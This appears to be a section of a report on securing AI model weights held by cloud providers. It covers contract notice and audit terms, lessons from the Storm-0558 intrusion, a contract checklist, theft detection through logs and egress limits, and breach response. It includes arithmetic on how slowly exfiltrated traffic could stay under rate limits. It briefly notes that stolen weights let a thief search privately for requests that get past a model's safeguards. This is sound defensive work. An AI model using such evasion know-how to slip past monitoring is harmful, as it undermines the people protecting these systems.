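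In its Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) promises "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content. The agreement's clauses on security, termination and liability contain no duty to report a breach and no right of audit. AWS's promise to report breaches is in the data processing addendum, which it includes in its service terms. Law Insider's *Common use of Security Incident Clause in Contracts* reproduces the addendum's wording, under which AWS will notify customers of a security incident "without undue delay after becoming aware".

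AWS's *Data Processing Addendum* (2019) promises customers notice of breaches affecting "Customer Data", which it defines as personal data only. If the current version keeps that definition, a customer has no standard promise of notice about weights that contain no personal data. A developer should ask AWS about this in writing, since changing that definition would solve the problem.

Google and Microsoft use broader definitions. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* is part of its cloud agreements. *What “Data Incident” Actually Means in the Google Cloud Data Processing Addendum* (Sharp, 2026) quotes its April 2026 promise to "notify Customer promptly". The promise covers customer data in general, which should include weights. Microsoft's data protection addendum also covers data that customers give to its support staff. That is valuable after Midnight Blizzard, though the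 addendum may not cover an email to an account manager.

| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered by a breach notice | Personal data, on the older definition | Customer data and support data | Customer data |
| Deadline | Without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay | Promptly and without undue delay |
| Audit | Auditors' reports; customers use any audit right by asking AWS to carry out its regular audit | Auditors' reports, with more if data protection law requires it | Auditors' reports, and an audit by the customer if privacy law requires it |
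| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees for the service concerned | 12 months' fees for the product concerned | 12 months' fees |

None of the three sets a deadline in hours. "Without undue delay" lets the provider decide how much to investigate before notifying the customer, and the time starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident affecting the customer's data. A provider may know for weeks that someone is in its network before it can tell whose data they reached.

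The liability terms offer almost nothing for stolen weights. AWS excludes the two main losses, lost profits and "the value of your content", and caps other damages at the past year's fees for the service that gave rise to the claim. If the thief took the model from storage, the cap could be based on the storage bill rather than the far larger bill for chips. Storing a two-terabyte model costs about $550 a year at AWS's long-standing US list price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month. A real developer stores much more than one model, but the example shows why damages offer little protection.

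The agreement gives AWS much more freedom to respond to security risks than it gives customers. AWS can suspend an account immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk. A customer that wants to leave because AWS has breached the agreement must first give it 30 days to fix the breach, but a theft of weights can't be undone. The theft may not even be a breach, since AWS promises only reasonable measures.

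AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version on its website. Assessors should keep a dated copy of every document the contract refers to, and developers should ask for the security clauses to stay fixed for the whole term.

### What audit reports show and omit

When a customer asks for evidence, a provider usually offers standard reports. These are useful, mainly because the provider's auditors have seen things the customer will not.

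| Report | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accountant's opinion on the design of the controls on one date | Whether the controls worked |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls worked over a period of months, with the auditor's tests and any exceptions | Systems outside the scope, and attacks the controls were never meant to stop |
| ISO 27001 certificate | That the company has a working process for managing security risks | The results of individual tests |
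| FedRAMP authorisation | That an independent assessor tested a cloud service against US government controls | Other regions and services, and requirements the government has not set |

An assessor should first check the scope of the audit, because a SOC 2 report on a storage service may not cover the office email, the support tools or the BMCs. The report also lists suppliers whose controls the auditor did not test, and controls that the customer is supposed to provide. SOC 2 always covers security, but confidentiality is optional, so the assessor should ask about it if it is missing. For ISO 27001, the assessor should request the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose and its reasons for leaving others out.

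A provider can meet every compliance requirement and still have a serious weakness. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that US government requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. A careful auditor could therefore have missed the risk from Microsoft's old consumer signing key. The Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older authorisations and that government experts specially review services in high-impact cases.

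Audit reports also arrive late. A report covering the year to September may not reach the customer until December, and it won't cover a server the provider installed in October. A developer can reasonably use these reports to rule out careless providers for hosting weights, but they can't show that a careful provider would withstand the attackers the developer plans for at SL3 or above.

### Inspection rights that banks already have

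Banks face the same difficulty, and the EU has given them a remedy. DORA also sets out what financial companies' contracts with their technology suppliers must contain. For services that support critical or important functions, Article 30 requires:

- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank, its regulator and anyone the bank appoints
- copies of relevant documents during an on-site inspection, if they are critical to the supplier's operations
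- the supplier's full cooperation, and its participation in the bank's realistic attack tests where the law requires those tests
- notice of any development that might materially affect the service.

The supplier must also help when an incident affects the service, free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another way to provide the same assurance.

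An AI developer can't rely on DORA for its own weights, but it can copy the wording into its contracts. Providers already accept these terms from banks and have staff who handle the inspections, so they can't easily call the terms unworkable. They could fairly reply that banks have regulators behind them, and that admitting every customer to every data centre would weaken security. A developer that has committed tens of billions of dollars to a provider has bargaining power from its spending, but a small developer has neither that nor a regulator's backing.

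Audit rights matter more for permitting specific checks than for allowing data centre visits. An auditor could read firmware chips from a random sample of servers, examine who approved recent software releases, or plant a harmless secret and try to reach it from another account. A visit is probably the least useful part of an audit, because a visitor sees locked cages and cameras but learns little about the hypervisor or the identity system. Developers that share a provider could also appoint one auditor between them, as some European financial companies do through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. They would pay less, and the provider would have to answer the questions only once.

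### The Board's advice on disclosure

After Storm-0558, the Board examined how Microsoft's customers had learned of the intrusion. Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June 2023, a week after the State Department had raised the alarm. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. In July, Microsoft named Commerce as a victim in its first blog post on the intrusion, without warning the department beforehand.

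Some individual victims ignored the notices because they looked like spam. Congressman Don Bacon suspected that an email prompting him to change his password was fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. About a month later, the FBI told him that someone had read his mail. Microsoft also faced legal and contractual limits on identifying victims to the government without their consent, and it delayed contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts.

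Microsoft had a point about uncertainty, since some of its early advice did send investigators in the wrong direction. But a customer can act on a notice that is honest about its gaps. The Board recommended that cloud providers:

- report suspected state-backed attacks on their infrastructure and corporate systems to the US government, even without a legal duty
- tell customers what they do not yet know, as well as what they do
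- promptly correct significant errors in their statements
- publish all vulnerabilities through the public CVE catalogue, including those that customers don't need to fix themselves
- give high-risk victims a notice they will recognise, and check that they received it
- log all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own, and give customers those logs free for at least six months.

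The Board could not enforce these recommendations. It lost all its members in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory boards, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the memo, which gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources".

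Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, called the Board vital to US cybersecurity and urged the administration to improve it. Four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to revive the Board, according to MeriTalk. Barnabi reports in *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* that they included Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee.

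The loss of the Board matters to customers because Microsoft corrected its account of the stolen key only after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Unless the department restores the Board or another body takes over its work, a customer that doubts its provider's explanation will have to question the provider itself, and it is more likely to succeed if its contract entitles it to an answer.

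### A checklist for a contract that covers weights

The provider's strongest objection to early notice is that first reports are often wrong and may reach the intruder. A contract can address this by limiting the first notice to a few named people and allowing the provider to say it is unsure. A 24-hour deadline is realistic, because NIS2 already sets one for warning the authorities and the UK bill would too.

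| Clause | What the developer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Protected material | Weights, checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, decryption keys, access credentials and support correspondence, whether or not they contain personal data |
| Trigger for notice | Reasonable suspicion of unauthorised access to this material, or to a system that could read it, copy it or grant access to it. Include the provider's office network, support system and signing keys |
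| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours of suspicion, daily updates while the facts are changing, and prompt written corrections |
| Recipients | At least two named people, reached by phone and able to verify the caller. No reliance on email that the intruder may be reading |
| Content | Affected systems and regions, earliest known access, what the provider does not know, and whether the intruder got into the platform or one customer's account |
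| Evidence | Preservation of relevant logs from the first suspicion, including those of the provider's staff. Free copies for the developer or its investigator, and at least six months of logs kept by default |
| Signing-key records | Logs of access to signing keys, kept while each key is in use and for two years afterwards, as the Board recommended |
| Vulnerabilities | Notice of any flaw that could have let another customer reach the weights, even if the provider has repaired it. The notice should state whether exposed keys still work |
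| Audit | An annual inspection by the developer or an independent expert, and another after a serious incident. Name the layers in scope, from BMCs to the identity system |
| Testing | Permission for agreed isolation tests and for firmware checks on servers the developer does not choose in advance with the provider |
| Staff and subcontractors | Equivalent duties for everyone who can affect the weights, and advance notice of new subcontractors, countries and support arrangements |
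| Government orders | Notice before disclosure where the law permits it, a challenge to orders that are too broad, and disclosure of the minimum |
| Sharing information | Advance consent for the provider to tell named authorities that the developer is a victim, and for the developer to share the notice with regulators and its other providers |
| Liability | A separate, higher limit for loss of weights, which also covers the cost of investigating and replacing keys. Remove any exclusion for the value of content |
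| Exit | The right to move the weights immediately after a serious breach, without paying the rest of a minimum commitment |
| Deletion | A date for deleting every copy, backups included, with written confirmation. Under AWS's standard terms, content normally stays in place for at least 30 days after the agreement ends |
| Changes to terms | No weakening of these clauses without the developer's signature |

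The addendum for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud already includes something close to the clause on government orders. AWS promises to challenge requests that conflict with EU law or are too broad, and to disclose only the minimum if it loses. A developer can reasonably ask for the same promise elsewhere.

The higher liability limit will be the hardest clause to win, and compensation can't recover stolen weights. A developer with little bargaining power should concentrate on the definition of protected material, the deadline and the named contacts, which place little burden on the provider. It should test these terms once a year by asking the provider to send the contacts an unannounced practice notice.

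## Detecting theft through the provider and responding to a breach notice

A provider can report a theft only if it notices one. Microsoft did not notice Storm-0558 until a customer alerted it, and neither Google nor AWS detected months of side-channel experiments on their clouds. A developer therefore needs its own ways to detect a theft, but it would have to rely mostly on logs written by the provider.

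When a program reads a file from cloud storage, the storage service handles the request and logs it. An intruder with a forged token has to go through that service, so the log records the read, but under a legitimate user's name. An intruder who reads the host machine's memory or copies the disks beneath the storage service bypasses it, so the customer's log has no record of the access. Someone who controls the logging system can delete entries or stop it from writing them.

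### How the State Department detected Storm-0558

Storm-0558 used forged tokens, so its activity was logged. MailItemsAccessed, a log in Microsoft's mail service, recorded each program that opened a mailbox. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA later imitated the attack with its own tokens and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating these entries.

The State Department's security team had used the log to list every application that opened its mailboxes and record how each normally behaved. A rule the team called "Big Yellow Taxi" raised an alert when an application departed from that pattern. The alerts on 16 June 2023 could have been ordinary activity, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The team rated the June alerts as moderate, investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

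Organisations that paid for the log also had to analyse it to detect an intrusion, and the Board heard that few did so in detail. The State Department had three years' experience of unusual mailbox access to draw on. Few, if any, of the other victims had the licence. Microsoft switched the log on for the Commerce Department after the intrusion but had not collected the earlier entries, so Commerce could not use the log to trace what the intruders had already done.

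A similar rule should work better for model weights than for mail, which thousands of employees open at all hours. Only a few automated accounts should read a finished model, mostly when a server starts. The developer can list those accounts, the programs they run and the addresses they connect from, and investigate any other read.

### What customers can log now

Microsoft has since extended the mail log and several others to customers with E3 or G3 licences and above. CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025) dates the rollout from September 2023 to June 2024, and says Microsoft doubled the standard retention period to 180 days. Microsoft turns on most of the logs automatically, but customers have to activate two that record searches. Some small-business licences also had auditing off by default when CISA published the playbook.

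More logging means more data to analyse. Microsoft warned customers that the new logs could send up to ten times as much data to their security monitoring systems, and that this could lead to unexpected costs.

The playbook covers mail, documents and chat, so a developer has to check separately whether its storage service records every read of a checkpoint. Even 180 days of logs may be too few, since Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 took the signing key about two years before using it. The developer should continuously copy its logs to a system outside the provider and keep them for several years. An intruder at the provider could then stop new entries but not delete those already copied.

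CISA also warns that intruders often tamper with logging or disable it. An Exchange administrator can edit the audit settings for mail, so an intruder with a forged administrator's token might be able to do the same. A simple precaution is to have a test account open a harmless file every hour and to raise an alarm if no log entry arrives. This would reveal that all logging had stopped, but not that someone had switched it off for one other account.

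### Signals from outside the provider

The most useful independent record is the log of a key service that the developer runs outside the provider's cloud. Each key the service releases should match a server that the developer meant to start. If the developer started 400 servers and the service released 401 keys, the extra key needs an explanation. The log would not reveal a theft from the memory of a server that had already received its key.

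The developer should record failed attestations too. Most will come from updates and configuration mistakes, so it should concentrate on failures that match no planned change. It should also investigate successful attestations from unfamiliar machines, because a thief with a stolen attestation key could pass the check.

Decoys can reveal an intruder who is still searching. Anthropic included honeypots (decoy systems) among its security measures in May 2025. A developer could place a file that looks like a valuable checkpoint where no real job would open it, but would have to rely on the provider's access log to learn that someone had. A better decoy is a password for a server that the developer runs elsewhere, because that server would record any attempt to use it. Putting such a password in a support ticket might also expose an intruder who was reading the provider's mail, as Midnight Blizzard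 read Microsoft's. An intruder who already knows where the weights are may never touch a decoy.

### What a limit on outgoing traffic can do

Large models take time to copy, and a limit on outgoing traffic slows copying further. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, which takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to send at 1 gigabit per second. The last column of the table is for a thief who first rounds each weight from two bytes to half a byte, which makes the model four times smaller but somewhat worse.

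| Total limit | Time to send 2 terabytes | Time to send 500 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

A rate limit helps only if the developer notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes. Storm-0558 had access for at least six weeks. The limit would have to be below 4.4 megabits per second to prevent a two-terabyte model from being fully copied out in that time, or below 1.1 megabits per second for the smaller version.

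The limit also has to apply to the whole site. If each of 1,000 servers may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 10 gigabits per second, enough to copy out a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes. A thief could stay within a site-wide limit by sending the model out slowly, hidden in normal traffic. At a site that sends out 300 gigabytes a day, a thief who added 5% would need about 133 days to copy out the same model.

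Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025 and said its security systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. It hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, even after compromising much of its other security. The company also learned what data was leaving its systems while working out the limits. In February 2026 it claimed only that they make a large theft slower and easier to detect. Anthropic still listed them among its controls in August, according to ai.rud.is. It didn't give the rate or specify whose equipment enforces it in either the May or the February description.

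A limit on outbound data in the provider's network is a setting in the provider's control plane. An intruder who controls the control plane could raise the limit, open another route, or copy the storage to another customer's account, where the limit does not apply. An altered network card or management controller might send data over a connection whose traffic nobody measures. The provider's traffic reports may also be wrong if they come from the same compromised systems.

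A developer that rents space for its own servers can measure outgoing traffic with its own equipment on the line out of the building. It usually can't do this in a hyperscaler's data centre, but it can send all its legitimate traffic through a gateway it runs elsewhere and compare the volume measured there with the outgoing traffic on the provider's bill. A large difference would need explaining, and an intruder might not think to hide it by altering the billing system. A match would prove little, because a copy of the weights could have left through someone else's account.

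### The first hours after a notice

Suppose a provider warns a developer that an intruder has been able to forge its access tokens. The following steps are an example response, based largely on what helped and hindered the victims of Storm-0558.

1. Call a known contact at the provider to confirm the notice. Coordinate by phone and through a messaging service that does not accept the provider's logins.
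2. Stop the outside key service from releasing decryption keys. Servers that have already loaded the model can keep running. If the keys are in the provider's own key service, disable them there and keep checking that they stay disabled.
3. Copy every available log to a system outside the provider, and switch on any log that is off. Save a record of the current permissions and network rules before changing them.
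4. Restrict the storage to a few known addresses, remove every permission that no running job needs, and lower the traffic limit. Check these changes repeatedly, since a forged administrator could reverse them.
5. Decide which systems to shut down.

The last and hardest decision is whether to cut off the intruders or leave systems running to study them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre faced this choice with the compromised mail systems, according to the Board. For model weights, the developer should cut off access first, because a thief needs only one complete copy. It can leave less sensitive systems running and watch those. Stopping a popular model is expensive, so the developer should decide in advance who may order it outside working hours.

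### The first week

The developer should replace credentials after the intruder can no longer forge tokens, because until then the intruder may be able to read any new password the developer stores with the provider. Revoking the signing key may not end the intruder's access immediately. Microsoft also had to clear cached data from other systems to cancel the credentials that came from the stolen key.

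The developer can immediately replace passwords for systems elsewhere, such as other clouds and code repositories, if it had stored them with the affected provider. Once the provider confirms that it has revoked the key and cleared the caches, the developer should replace:

- storage keys and sharing links, which may keep working after the forged tokens stop
- the credentials of every administrator and automated account that could read the weights or grant access to them
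- the keys that decrypt the weights, if anyone with a forged token could have obtained them.

It should also remove any account, application or permission that it can't explain, because an intruder may have created one in order to return.

Next, the developer should delete the copies it doesn't need at that provider, including old checkpoints, backups and replicas in other regions. It should start with unreleased models and any files that the provider's own services can decrypt. Before deleting anything, the developer should make sure it has an encrypted copy elsewhere. It should also ask when the provider's backups will expire. Rushing the model to a new provider would only add another copy that someone could steal.

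The developer should tell its executives, lawyers and other providers on the first day, and its reporting deadlines may already be running. It should call the national cyber security agency and the police early, because they can obtain evidence that neither the developer nor the cloud provider can. On 21 June 2023, US authorities used a legal order to get a copy of a server that Storm-0558 had rented, which later revealed another compromised State Department account. The developer should also quickly tell other developers that use the same provider, if the contract allows it.

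### Evidence to demand and mistakes to avoid

Microsoft gave the Commerce Department only parts of its logs, which left Commerce unable to assess the intrusion fully. A developer should ask its provider for:

- the earliest date on which the intruder could have had access, and how far back the logs behind that date go
- every service that would have accepted a forged token, and which of them the provider has checked
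- all requests made in the name of the developer's accounts, including those in the provider's internal logs, and any tokens it has no record of issuing
- every copy, backup or transfer of the developer's storage, from records that the customer's log does not depend on
- the addresses the intruder used
- the times at which the provider revoked the key, cleared the caches and replaced other keys that might be at risk.

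The developer can search its own logs for the addresses, but checking for connections from unfamiliar countries is an unreliable way to spot an attacker. Storm-0558 sometimes used servers near its victims, probably to blend in.

Treating an absence of log entries as proof of safety is dangerous, because logging may have been off. Anthropic had a similar problem with its filters for biological weapons requests. According to ai.rud.is, a setting switched the filters off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who were rating its models' answers, and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. The empty record could not show whether misuse had occurred, so Anthropic had to review the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

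An empty log is strong evidence against theft only if the log would probably have recorded one. Suppose investigators estimate a 20% chance of theft before checking the log. If the log would have recorded 95% of thefts, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it would have recorded half, the chance falls only to 11%. If the intruder could have switched off the log unnoticed, the chance stays close to 20%.

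Developers may also relax too early. Storm-0558 turned to phishing after its forged tokens stopped working, so staff who can approve access to the weights should expect phishing at that stage too, including messages from attackers posing as the provider's response team.

### Once the weights have left

The developer should record in writing whether each copy of the weights is stolen, possibly stolen or safe. It should call a copy safe only with positive evidence, such as proof that the provider held only encrypted files, together with a complete record of key releases from outside the provider. For a model with dangerous capabilities, a finding of "possibly stolen" is enough reason to warn the authorities.

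If the thief has an encrypted file but not the key, the developer can still prevent the file's use by encrypting its own copies with a new key and destroying every copy of the old one. The stolen file should then stay unreadable for as long as the encryption holds.

Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, the developer cannot recall it. The police may seize a server that holds the weights, but nobody can show that it held the only copy. Releasing a better model doesn't disable the stolen one either. The thief can also study the weights in private to find requests that get past the model's safeguards, then try them on the public version. The developer should therefore strengthen the safeguards on the version it still serves, and tell the authorities what the stolen model can do without safeguards.
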